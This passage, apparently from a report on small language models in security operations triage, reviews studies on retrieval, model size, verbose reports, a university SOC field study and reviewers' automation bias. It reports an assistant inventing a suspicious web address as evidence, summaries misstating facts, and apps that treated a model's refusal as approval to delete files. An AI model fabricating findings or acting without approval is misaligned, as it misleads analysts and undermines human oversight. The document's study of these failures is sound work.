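Levi and colleagues provide some evidence that reference material improves a model's judgement. They had OpenAI's o3 compare pairs of answers to security questions and checked its choices against those of human experts. The model agreed with the experts 80% of the time without reference material, and more than 90% of the time with documents that people had carefully chosen for the question. The higher figure is close to a best case, because an automatic search will often return less relevant documents. The paper also reports that web search raised the CyberPal models' average scores by between 1.6 and 3.5 points, but the researchers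 used search to prepare the training data, not during the test, so those figures don't show what retrieval would add in a working SOC.

Giving a model more documents doesn't always help. Levi and colleagues used at most four search results for each training example, partly because models tend to neglect the middle of a long text. If a SOC gives a model twenty reports, the model may miss the one relevant sentence.

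Retrieval can't supply unwritten local knowledge, and it doesn't fix poor investigation either. The agents in ALERT-BENCH already had a search tool. In 391 of the 602 cases where they missed an attack, their searches had returned records, but they still closed the alert. In the other 211, they treated an empty result as an answer. Rather than more search tools, such a model needs instructions or software that records an empty search as an open question, as AIDA does.

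### How much size explains

Size does matter when everything else stays the same. On root-cause mapping, Levi and colleagues found that the general Qwen3 models scored 50.0% with 4 billion parameters, 63.3% with 8 billion and 70.5% with 14 billion. With AIDA, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 caught 41 attacks, while the 8-billion-parameter version caught five.

Training can matter more than size. Security training raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on root-cause mapping from 50.0% to 81.2%. That was a bigger gain than moving to the 14-billion-parameter model would have brought, and it put the smaller model slightly ahead of a general model with 120 billion parameters. Beyond 8 billion parameters, the CyberPal models barely improved on either CTI-Bench task. But their training was designed around security catalogues much like those in the test, so the gain may be smaller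 on other work.

Akhtar, Khan and Parkinson (2026) also found, in *Fine-Tuning Small Language Models for Solution-Oriented Windows Event Log Analysis*, that training can close the gap between small and large models. They trained both on the same 10,000 synthetic log entries and had nine experts judge the results on real Windows logs. The small models rivalled the larger ones at finding problems and proposing fixes, and in two model families, Bloom and Gemma, the small versions clearly outperformed the larger ones. According to the abstract, small models consistently outperformed larger ones, which is a stronger claim than the one in the paper's introduction.

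Small models have a clearer disadvantage with long and complicated documents. Levi and colleagues also used a test in which the model reads a full threat report and must select every correct answer and no wrong ones. CyberPal scored 19.4% with 4 billion parameters, 38.6% with 8 billion and 45.1% with 14 billion, while GPT-4o scored 53.6%. Security training didn't reliably help on this test. It lowered the 8-billion model's score by four points, although that model improved when partly correct answers earned credit. Levi and colleagues skipped a companion test on malware because its prompts can be sixteen times longer than anything the CyberPal models had seen in training. An investigation that fills a model's input with logs may also exceed the length it was trained on.

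A model's age seems to matter at least as much as its size. In CESBench, all six models released in 2026 scored higher than all five older ones. MiniMax-M2.5, with 230 billion parameters, beat the older DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion. Llama 3.1 8B caught five attacks and Qwen3.5 9B caught 50. The two are nearly the same size, but Qwen3.5 was released more than a year later, which may explain much of the difference. Newer models also differ from older ones in training data and methods, and none of these studies separates the causes.

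Model size explains some of the factual errors and more of the trouble with long documents. It explains little of the poor investigation in ALERT-BENCH, where one large model missed between 3% and 70% of attacks, depending on how the researchers organised its work. Size has almost nothing to do with missing local knowledge, because a model of any size lacks that knowledge until someone supplies it.

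This weakens the case for any rule that ties human review to a model's size. GPT-4.1 in its best ordinary design dismissed 91 of 225 attacks, and a SOC that trusted it because it was large would have missed those attacks. The model cards' restrictions don't depend on size, but they apply equally to models with results like Llama's and models with results like Qwen's. A trial on the SOC's own alerts is a better guide, if it uses the exact model, instructions and search tools the SOC plans to run and the team repeats it after changing any of them.

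## Long answers and the effort of checking them

A trial on a SOC's own alerts can show how often a model's verdicts are right, but the effort of checking them also depends on what the model writes around each verdict. Verbosity, meaning more text than the reader needs to decide, slows human validation and can make it less reliable.

Language models produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so longer answers take longer to finish. In the lateral-movement system described earlier, writing the explanation took more than half of the 6.3 seconds.

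Extra text also makes the claim that needs checking harder to find. Suppose a model writes 600 words about a login from abroad and recommends closing the alert. The recommendation depends entirely on one sentence in the fourth paragraph, which states that the employee has logged in from that country before. An analyst could check that with one search, but first has to find the sentence among a definition of phishing, general advice on passwords and a restatement of the alert.

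Readers may also mistake length for thoroughness. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model whether its answers were right or wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, found no effect on confidence, which averaged between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7 with or without an explanation. It compared kinds of explanation, not lengths, so it doesn't contradict the first result. None of these studies tested analysts checking alerts.

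### Do small models write more?

Small models may pad their security reports where they lack knowledge, but there is little direct evidence of this because the relevant studies test general chat, games or mathematics.

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 models 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as a question about the largest planet. They counted the characters each model wrote beyond the shortest sufficient answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the least wordy, typically writing 23 extra characters. Wordiness didn't follow a model's capability or age. The researchers attribute it mainly to post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to act as an assistant, in which longer answers tend to score higher.

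Other comparisons suggest that training affects output length more than size does. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that on one board game Llama 3.1 8B used about 1,600 tokens and Qwen3 8B about 6,600, although the two are the same size. *Ministral 3* (2026), on small models from the French company Mistral, reports that adding long worked examples to the training data improved science and mathematics scores but also led to "internal monologues and backtracking". Size did affect visible text in *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), but there the larger Qwen models tended to write longer replies to a thank-you message than the smaller ones.

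Small models look worse when the count includes the reasoning they write before answering. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, coding and science. Qwen3.5 9B averaged 116,200 tokens per question and got 21.5% right, while a version with 397 billion parameters averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. An analyst doesn't have to read the reasoning, but does have to wait for it. At 50 tokens a second, 116,200 tokens would take almost 39 minutes. Triage should need far fewer tokens. The usual gap between models is also probably smaller, because Du and colleagues chose questions on which the models' token counts differed most.

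Training can affect answer length more than model size does. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), moving from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 4 billion cut the average answer length by 29%. Switching to an instruction-trained version of the same size cut it by another 42%.

Some evidence suggests that models write more when they are unsure. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024) found this in all four models it tested. When no informative first word stands out, the model tends to pick a safe opening, such as repeating the question, and then has to keep going. But the answers in that test were so short that uncertainty rose sharply at around three tokens. Small models aren't the only ones that pad their answers. Borisov and colleagues note that GPT-4 did so in about half its answers on some of the same researchers' tasks. A SOC can measure report length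 during the trial, but it can't conclude from length alone that a 600-word report is less reliable than a 300-word one, or that a small model wrote it.

### What reading costs

Adults read English nonfiction silently at about 238 words a minute. The table below applies that speed to 100 reports and to the 950 dismissals in the earlier example. The middle two lengths, 181 and 441 words, are the lowest and highest model averages in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) when answers had no length limit. The other two are invented.

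| Words per report | Time to read 100 reports | Time to read 950 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50 minutes | 8 hours |
| 181 | 76 minutes | 12 hours |
| 441 | 3.1 hours | 29 hours |
| 600 | 4.2 hours | 40 hours |

These times cover reading alone. In the earlier example, the analyst has five minutes per review. Reading a 600-word report takes half of that, leaving two and a half minutes to look at the evidence, while a 120-word report leaves four and a half. If the SOC keeps the five-minute limit, longer reports will mean less checking. If it allows more time, each review costs more, and fewer alerts are worth reviewing.

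Longer reports contain more statements that could be wrong. If each statement had an independent 2% chance of being false, a report with four statements would have an 8% chance of containing at least one error, and a report with twenty would have a 33% chance.

A generous word limit can make answers longer. When *Measuring Argument Salience* capped answers at 1,000 words, every model wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as it had with no cap.

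### When a short summary leaves out too much

A tight length limit also carries risks. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to summarise each of 50 closed incidents from Google's security team in two or three sentences. Fifteen analysts read the incident records and made 211 comparisons between the model's summaries and those that colleagues had written at the time.

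The analysts reported that the model's summary omitted important details in 35% of the comparisons (62% for malware incidents) and contained inaccuracies in 42%. One summary implied that security software had blocked some malware before it ran, but the first stage had run. Someone relying on that summary would have no reason to ask what the first stage did.

The model's summaries were short but still padded. Their median length was 349 characters, or roughly 55 words, compared with 264 characters for the human ones. Analysts called them too wordy in 33 comparisons and complained of filler, such as a statement that security systems had detected the incident. The prompt's instructions to avoid technical words and dates and to write for a junior colleague may have caused some of the omissions.

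Analysts preferred the human summary to the model's unedited draft in 61% of the comparisons. After analysts edited the model's drafts, two other analysts made 150 comparisons between the edited drafts and the original human summaries, and preferred the edited version in 77% of them. The originals were at a disadvantage because analysts wrote them during ordinary work, without an experimenter asking for their best effort.

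Editing the drafts also took effort, as 44 of 75 needed at least a little factual correction. Analysts spent an average of 250 seconds editing a draft and 310 seconds writing a summary from scratch, but the difference could be due to chance. One analyst said that when a draft contained made-up information, checking and correcting it took longer than writing a new one.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model that Google runs in its own data centres, so the error rates may not apply to a current small model. But the study shows that a SOC can't judge a report by its length. A useful report has to be short and still include the facts the decision depends on.

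### Fourteen months in a university SOC

In September 2026, Banstola, Irving and colleagues at the University of South Florida published *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a field study of local models doing this kind of work. Two doctoral students spent fourteen months as first-tier analysts in a large university's security operations center (SOC) and built an assistant, the Companion, based on the steps they and their colleagues followed by hand.

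An analyst gives the Companion a ticket, which is the SOC's record of an alert. The model looks up the outside address in reputation services, searches the SIEM for the internal computer that contacted it, and finds out who owns that computer. It then drafts a report for the analyst, who decides how to close the ticket. The models had 20 to 35 billion parameters and ran on one machine inside the SOC. Most tickets used a 30-billion-parameter model, which is above the limit of about 20 billion set earlier for a small model. The Companion's tools could only read data, so a bad investigation could waste time but could not alter any data.

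Six experienced analysts used it voluntarily on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. Banstola and colleagues compared each draft with the report that the analyst finally filed:

| Part of the draft | Tickets in which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Content, in whole or in part | 98 (91%) |
| Verdict | 72 (67%) |
| Recommendation | 74 (69%) |

Analysts usually accepted the evidence and made the decision themselves. In 34 tickets they deleted the Companion's proposed action, such as blocking an address, and recommended no action. They kept almost as much of its wording in those tickets as in the others.

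The 69% makes the recommendations look better than they were because it includes 38 tickets in which the Companion judged the activity benign and proposed nothing, so the analyst had nothing to delete. Analysts kept the recommendation in 36 of the other 70 tickets (51%). If the Companion had acted on its proposals without approval, it would often have taken an action that the analyst thought unnecessary.

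The verdict figure isn't an accuracy rate either, because analysts had read the Companion's draft before reaching their own verdict, and nobody independently established which was right. Outright conflict was rare. In seven tickets, the Companion called the activity malicious and the analyst closed it as benign, but Banstola and colleagues found only one clear error by the Companion among them. In that ticket, the alert had included a link about a known piece of malware as background, and the Companion wrote as if that malware were on the university's computer.

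Most of the disagreement came from cases where the Companion was unsure. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same rule, which detects Cloudflare tunnels. A tunnel makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet through a temporary web address. Attackers use tunnels to control computers they have broken into, and students use them to show each other their projects. Each alert looked suspicious by itself, but the analysts knew that tunnels were common on a campus network, a fact that none of the Companion's tools contained.

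A SOC could write the fact into the model's instructions, and the Companion let analysts do so. They would have to word it carefully, because an instruction that tunnels are harmless would also cover one set up by an intruder. If the instruction said instead that tunnels are common on student devices, a tunnel from the payroll server would still look suspicious.

### Why screenshots mattered

At first the Companion reported its search results as text. The text was correct, but analysts did not want to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand, which cancelled out any time saved. In late May the researchers changed the software so that a browser also opened every page the Companion looked up and took a screenshot for the report.

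A language model can invent a convincing sentence about a reputation service, but the model in this study could produce only text, so it couldn't invent a screenshot. Screenshots let analysts see the service's own page at a glance, and analysts in that SOC already included them in the reports they wrote by hand. After the change, they kept at least some of the Companion's screenshots in 90% of tickets.

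The researchers saw a clear change in attitude, but the figures can't show how much of it the screenshots caused. Only three tickets came before the change, even though the Companion had been available for four weeks. The median share of a draft's wording that reached the final report was 50% for those three and 96.7% for the 105 that followed. (A report written from scratch still scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and computers.)

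The layout of the report also seems to have mattered. The median was 69.8% for the 38 tickets that used the original instructions, even though at most three of them predated the screenshots. It was 98.2% for the 55 tickets where analysts used their own instructions, often written to get a layout they preferred. Analysts who liked the Companion may also have been more willing to write instructions for it, so layout may not explain the whole difference.

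The three heaviest users estimated that the Companion saved them roughly 30 to 50% of their time. One closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with an estimated 15 minutes by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, longer than the 8 minutes that analyst had estimated for a routine ticket. The study has no measured times for manual work, and analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion, so the saving is uncertain.

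In one ticket, the Companion's draft listed a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. The address had the same four-word form as a real tunnel address, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a genuine finding. The analyst asked where the address had come from and found that the Companion had invented it.

### A report that an analyst can check

That question suggests how to design the report. If every piece of evidence has to come with its source, an invented address has no source to show. The report also needs to keep the evidence separate from the proposed action, since the analysts in the field study often accepted one and rejected the other. Four fields are enough for most alerts. This example is invented:

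| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Probably an attack. Someone other than the payroll clerk appears to be using the clerk's account. |
| Evidence and source | Forty failed logins, then a success at 02:14 from an address abroad (mail server log, lines attached). At 02:19, a new rule began forwarding the clerk's mail to an outside address (mail settings, screenshot attached). |
| Not checked | Whether the clerk is travelling. A search of the clerk's laptop logs returned nothing, which may mean that the laptop had stopped sending them. |
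| Proposed action | Lock the account. An administrator can unlock it, but the clerk can't work until then. |

An analyst can read the example in less than half a minute and see that the next step is to find out whether the clerk is abroad.

Some experimental results support showing the evidence. In *What Else Do I Need to Know?* (2023), people accepted a question-answering system's output more than 80% of the time, although it was right only 76% of the time. When the researchers showed them relevant background information, they accepted fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones.

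Tsegai and colleagues found that models treated a search that returned nothing as a sign of safety. The field for what was not checked addresses this failure. Ordinary software should fill in that field and the sources from its own record of the searches, because a model that invents a finding can also invent a citation. A link can give analysts the model's full reasoning if they want it.

This format could still fail if the model cites true but unimportant evidence and omits the log line that matters, as Gemini did with the malware that ran. No one has tested these four fields together in a SOC. A team could test them during its trial by giving analysts some reports in this format and others in the model's usual style, with known errors in both, and comparing how many errors the analysts catch and how long they take.

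### Models that return only a choice

Some new models avoid verbosity by writing no prose. In September 2026, the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first of what it calls System One models. The model receives evidence, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer. In October, *SecJev* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced security versions with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters.

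SecJev reads everything in a single pass and gives each possible answer *k* a score, *z*ₖ. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / [exp(*z*₁ / *T*) + … + exp(*z*ₙ / *T*)]

Here *n* is the number of possible answers, and *T* is a setting that makes the model more or less confident without changing which answer comes first. If the scores for "escalate", "wait" and "dismiss" are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% when *T* is 1, and 51%, 31% and 19% when *T* is 2.

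The 4-billion-parameter version took about a tenth of a second to answer a short question on a consumer graphics card. It averaged 94.5% accuracy over 14 tasks, but those tasks involved very different kinds of work. It scored 99.9% on six tasks that applied a stated rule to the evidence, such as whether an account had too many failed logins. Those results have little practical value by themselves, because ordinary software had calculated the correct answers from the same rules. It scored 85.2% on five tasks that involved recognising an attack from network traffic or similar data.

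Chen and colleagues asked two people with backgrounds in AI and cybersecurity to answer 100 questions from those five tasks, using the evidence the model receives. Both judged the evidence sufficient for only 28. The correct labels were based on how the researchers who collected the data had run each experiment, which the evidence often didn't reveal. When the model gives no written reason, an analyst can't tell whether it has learned real patterns that people can't see or quirks of those experiments that won't occur elsewhere.

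An analyst who receives "escalate, 93%" has almost nothing to read and no claim to check. To validate the verdict, the analyst must either investigate the alert from the beginning, which took 75 minutes on average in Prophet's survey, or trust the number. On Chen's test questions, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by only about two percentage points on average, but most of those questions came from the same sources as the training data, so a SOC would have to measure the gap again on its own alerts.

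Most of SecJev's speed advantage comes from leaving out the prose. Chen and colleagues also trained an ordinary language model of the same size to answer with a single token. It was almost as fast and reached 94.3% accuracy. A SOC can therefore get quick verdicts from an ordinary small model and ask the same model for a written report when an alert needs one.

### When software treats the choice as permission

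Software can easily act on a probability, and developers soon connected these models to tools that take actions. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reported 1,359 security vulnerabilities in 523 applications that use System One models. Most were faults in the surrounding software, so a correct answer from the model would not have prevented them.

One home-automation program unlocked a front door when the user asked to lock it. The model had picked an option whose description included locking, but the program translated that option into the unlock command. Another program used a model to check whether a command was safe to run. When the model's provider refused the request, the program treated the missing answer as approval and allowed a file deletion without asking the user. Li and colleagues traced 77 vulnerabilities to programs that continued unsafely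 after a model failed to give a usable answer.

Many other programs didn't fully enforce their own rules about what the model's verdict allowed. A model may be right that a command is harmless even if the person who issued it isn't allowed to run it. Likewise, in a security operations center, a correct verdict that an account is under attack doesn't mean the model is allowed to lock it.

Some developers avoid human approval because it interrupts automated work. One developer knew that an attacker could replace a script after the model approved it and before it ran, but decided against requiring manual approval because that would have stopped a group of programs that run scripts unattended.

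Li and colleagues collected these cases from public code repositories in the ten weeks after Jev's release. The total doesn't show how often such applications fail in use, or whether they are less secure than applications built on models that write prose, but the cases give a SOC specific faults to test for. Before connecting a choice-only model to any action, the team should switch the model off, send it malformed input, and make it return each possible answer in turn. Throughout these tests, the team should confirm that the software waits for a person whenever it lacks a valid answer.

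## Whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes

The earlier estimates of a review's value assumed that the reviewer corrects 80% of the model's errors, but that figure was invented. When researchers planted wrong verdicts, security analysts corrected about half of them, and doctors in some tests corrected far fewer.

Automation bias is the usual explanation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the machine didn't flag. An analyst makes an error of commission by locking an account because the model misread a login, and an error of omission by overlooking an intruder because the model raised no alarm.

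### A trial with planted verdicts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most direct test on security analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent in the trial. The 167 participants were professional analysts from outside the company. They judged emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing (messages that try to trick the reader into giving up a password or opening malware).

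Each analyst marked 25 emails as malicious or not malicious and couldn't go back to change an answer. Good-faith participants earned between $35 and $85 depending on their speed and accuracy, and spotting an attack scored four times as many points as clearing a harmless email. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- 52 analysts worked without the agent and saw the emails in random order.
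- 56 saw the agent's verdict and its reasons, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue.
- 59 had the queue in that same order but saw no verdicts and didn't know an agent had sorted it.

The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so the analysts had no mistakes to catch. Bono therefore reversed some verdicts and attached a plausible explanation to each. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the explanation the agent had written for a genuine one. Every queue contained one attack with a false "harmless" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. That gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft had measured on large samples. Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the others were right.

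| Email and verdict | Result | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly called malicious | Analyst calls it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly called harmless | Analyst calls it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Attack, falsely called harmless | Analyst misses the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, falsely called malicious | Analyst calls it malicious | 54% | 48% |

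The false "harmless" verdict did the most damage. About 26 of the 56 analysts who saw it missed the attack, compared with about 9 of the 52 who judged the same kind of email unaided, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The order of the queue might explain part of the gap. Analysts with the agent saw this email among 19 harmless ones, after finishing the suspicious group, while unaided analysts could see it at any point in the queue. Results from the group with the sorted queue but no verdicts could have separated the two effects, but Bono doesn't report how that group did on the planted emails.

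When the agent wrongly called an email malicious, analysts who saw its verdict made the same mistake 54% of the time, compared with 48% for the unaided group. The difference was not statistically significant. Analysts with the agent also spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the unaided group did, and Bono concludes that they weren't rubber-stamping the agent's "malicious" verdicts. The extra time supports that conclusion better than the error rates do, because each analyst saw only one such email and the trial could have missed an increase of as much as 25 percentage points. Whatever the cause, reviewers accepted more than half of the false verdicts. The five emails Bono used were evidently hard to judge, since analysts without the agent got them wrong nearly as often.

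Bono doesn't present the agent as a small model, and phishing emails are easier to judge in isolation than most SOC alerts. A borrowed explanation may also be more or less convincing than the one a model would write for its own mistake. The trial is useful mainly because it measured the reviewer separately from the agent, which the studies of model accuracy could not do.

### Should analysts skip what the agent calls harmless?

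Microsoft's product closes the emails that its agent classifies as harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono argues that this is the right design. Analysts who see a verdict of "harmless" usually agree with it, so Bono thinks having them review those emails would take a lot of time and add very little protection.

The trial's own figures suggest that the protection is worth more than that. If the agent has a recall of 80%, the share of attacks that someone catches is:

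flagged emails only: 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70

all emails: 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.54 = 0.81

Reviewing everything would catch about 11 more attacks in every hundred. This figure is calculated from the trial's averages and assumes they would hold in daily work.

Reading the unflagged emails as well takes considerable time. Bono reports an average of 2.8 seconds for each malicious email and 1.8 seconds for each harmless one, but these are almost certainly minutes, because nobody can open an email's files and judge them in two seconds. An analyst would then spend 14 minutes on the five flagged emails and 36 on the other twenty, catching an attack every four minutes in the first group and every 67 minutes in the second. Many organisations would happily pay for the extra reading at that rate. But a fifth of the emails in the trial were attacks. With 20 attacks in 1,000 emails, as in the earlier example, and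 the same error rates, each additional attack caught would take nearly 14 hours of reading.

Bono's argument also has a weak step. Analysts agreed with the false harmless verdicts largely because they could see them, so a SOC could hide the verdict instead of removing the analyst. If people judged the dismissed emails without seeing the verdict and still missed only 17% of the attacks among them, the total would rise to 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.83, or 87%. The table repeats the calculation for two other levels of recall, the roughly 60% that GPT-4.1 reached in its best ordinary design on the ALERT-BENCH alerts and the roughly 93% that Qwen3.5 9B reached with the AIDA design.

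| Agent's recall | Review flagged emails only | Review all, verdicts visible | Review all, harmless verdicts hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 74% | 86% |
| 80% | 70% | 81% | 87% |
| 93% | 82% | 86% | 88% |

The harm from skipping the dismissed emails grows with the share of attacks the agent misses, so a SOC needs to know its model's recall before it copies Microsoft's design.

Hiding the verdicts also leads to more false alarms. Analysts without the agent called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, while those who could see a correct verdict did so for 14%. In a queue like the trial's, blind review would produce about seven false alarms among the emails the agent dismissed, instead of three. Analysts might also look less carefully at emails they know the agent has already cleared.

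Bono's trial tested whether skipping would keep recall within about three points of manual work, and the results don't establish that it did. Unaided analysts caught 79% of the attacks, against 70% for those using the skipping design with an imperfect agent. Adjusting for the analysts' experience reduced the gap to four points. Bono finds no loss of protection because the difference was not significant, but a nonsignificant difference could still exceed three points. Analysts using the skipping design were clearly faster, finding about three times as many attacks per minute under the same pessimistic assumptions, which matters to a team that could never have read the whole queue.

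The trial's rates also change the figures in the earlier example of 1,000 alerts. A reviewer checking the 50 proposed account locks would stop 16 of the 35 mistaken ones, instead of the earlier 28, and would wrongly cancel about two of the 15 correct ones. Checking the 950 dismissals would catch between two and three of the five missed attacks and take about 29 hours for each attack caught.

### At work, and in medicine

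Banstola and colleagues studied analysts in a university SOC, and their findings fit these results. Going by the reported counts, the analysts accepted all 38 of the assistant's benign verdicts. All seven outright conflicts were over "malicious" verdicts, and no analyst added an action that the assistant hadn't proposed.

The assistant may have been right all 38 times, but nobody rechecked those tickets independently, so the records would look the same if it had been wrong once or twice. The researchers are somewhat reassured by how often analysts rewrote verdicts and caught errors. But they also note that the assistant had no official status and that analysts used it at their own risk, so some of the caution may fade once managers approve such a tool. The researchers had also offered it only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced, to reduce the chance that mistakes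 in its output would be missed.

In medicine, even experienced reviewers can defer to wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. When a SOC deploys a good model, its analysts similarly see a run of correct answers before the first wrong one.

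Other studies find smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent but appeared to make the errors worse, although the researchers caution that they had few cases. The 7% figure can't be compared directly with the radiologists' results, because the pathology study counted only errors that people would probably not have made without the AI, while the mammography study counted every wrong answer given after a wrong suggestion.

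The rarity of real cases may affect reviewers' accuracy as much as the AI does. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support lowered radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) by 7% and cut their reading time by 38%. The study used a set of images with an unusually high proportion of cancers, and even without AI, its radiologists caught markedly more of them than the original screeners had in ordinary work. One plausible reason is that people search harder when they expect to find something. In Microsoft's trial, one email in five was an attack, compared with about one alert in ten thousand in the large SOC cited earlier, so the 54% of missed attacks that Bono's analysts recovered may well overstate what analysts would recover in daily triage.

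### Faster and more accurate with help

People who overlook a machine's mistakes can still do better with the machine than without it. In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, compared analysts working by hand with those using investigation software from Dropzone AI. It randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to one method or the other. Each investigated two simulated alerts, one about access to cloud storage and one about failed logins. Those with the software finished 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other.

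The assisted group was also more accurate, though published figures differ on how much. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that the group reached the right conclusion 97% of the time on the storage alert, against 68% for manual work, and 85% against 63% on the login alert. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the same figures for the assisted group but 86% and 81% for manual work, which would reduce the advantage to 11 and 4 points. The alliance's headline claim of a 22 to 29% advantage matches only its own figures.

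Dropzone supported the project, and its chief executive promoted the results. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says in its press release that the company, a corporate member, had no influence on the content of the research.

The study shows that assistance can help with a hard investigation. It provides little evidence on whether reviewers catch the assistant's mistakes, because the published descriptions mention no planted errors. It also didn't test dismissals, because both alerts had already been escalated. Its most useful result for human validation is that the manual group was wrong more often but felt just as confident. Both groups rated their confidence at between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 4. Virtualization Review treats the similar ratings as a sign that the software didn't cause over-reliance, but they also show that a SOC can't assume a confident approval came from a careful check.

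### A model in which more review catches fewer attacks

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, argue that reviewing every alert can make a SOC worse at detecting attacks. Their argument is a calculation and not an experiment. Three layers of detection flag 98.4% of attacks, an analyst with limited time reviews some share *s* of the alerts, and the system acts on the rest by itself. The probability of detecting an attack and acting on it is then

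*D* = 0.984 × [0.90*s* + (1 − *s*)]

where 0.90 is the assumed chance that an analyst recognises a real attack. When analysts review 12% of the alerts, *D* is 0.971. When they review all of them, it falls to 0.885. The chance that a harmless event leads to action falls as well, from 0.126 to 0.007.

The first result follows necessarily from the formula. Analysts see only what the system has flagged, and every flagged attack they don't see counts as successfully handled. A review can therefore cancel a detection, but the model has no way for an analyst to catch an attack that the software dismissed. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that review would compare more favourably if automatic responses sometimes failed.

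The trade may still be worthwhile. In 1,000 events with 20 attacks, the rate used in the model, full review would miss about 1.7 more attacks but prevent action on about 117 false alarms. Few businesses would accept 117 more wrongly locked accounts to catch about two more attacks, unless those attacks were very costly.

That trade-off depends on the model's assumption that an analyst lets through 5% of false alarms, but analysts in Bono's Microsoft trial let through 54% of the planted ones. At that rate, full review would reduce false alarms only to about 0.077, more than ten times the published figure, and would miss slightly more attacks.

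Canale's simulation produced the opposite result. Having a person review every alert contained 32 of 73 attacks, while automatic containment stopped only 17, partly because the language model dismissed some of the real attacks. Review helps most when the model dismisses too many alerts. If the model mostly raises false alarms, the benefit of review depends on whether analysts can recognise a false alarm that the model has labelled an attack.

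### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before the model's appears should make the two more independent. Ghanem would require it wherever a person approves each action, and Ghanem gives a formula that shows why it matters. If *b* is the chance that the machine gets a case wrong and *t* is the chance that the reviewer then misses the error, the share of errors that gets past both is

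*P* = mean(*b*) × mean(*t*) + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The covariance term is zero if the reviewer is no more likely to err on cases the model gets wrong than on other cases. In Microsoft's trial, the agent missed 20% of attacks and analysts who saw its verdicts missed about 19%, so if their errors had been independent, about 4% of attacks would have got past both. The actual figure was about 9% (0.20 × 0.46), because analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had missed. The correlation between their errors therefore accounts for more than half of the attacks that got past both.

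Evidence that this remedy works is mixed and mostly from outside security. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research on cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept a machine's answer. In one-off decisions, this has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone, which may be why the screenshots in the university SOC were so useful. But three forcing measures failed among 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians making diagnoses, found that AI help improved their scores whether it came before or after they formed their own opinion, with no significant difference between the two. The trial compared overall performance, so it can't show which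 order is better for catching a wrong answer.

The unaided group in Microsoft's trial comes closest to a test with security analysts, and its 17% miss rate is encouraging. Ghanem presents the idea that reviewers catch the model's mistakes as a hypothesis that still needs an experiment.

People may also resent the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which the measures that best reduced over-reliance were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome. An analyst with a long queue could click any answer just to reveal the model's. The SOC could reduce the burden by showing the evidence the model has gathered and hiding only its verdict and recommendation.

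*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding uncertain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias but increased false negatives. Hiding a verdict only when the model is unsure is therefore a poor fit for a SOC worried about wrongly dismissing real threats.

### Planted test cases

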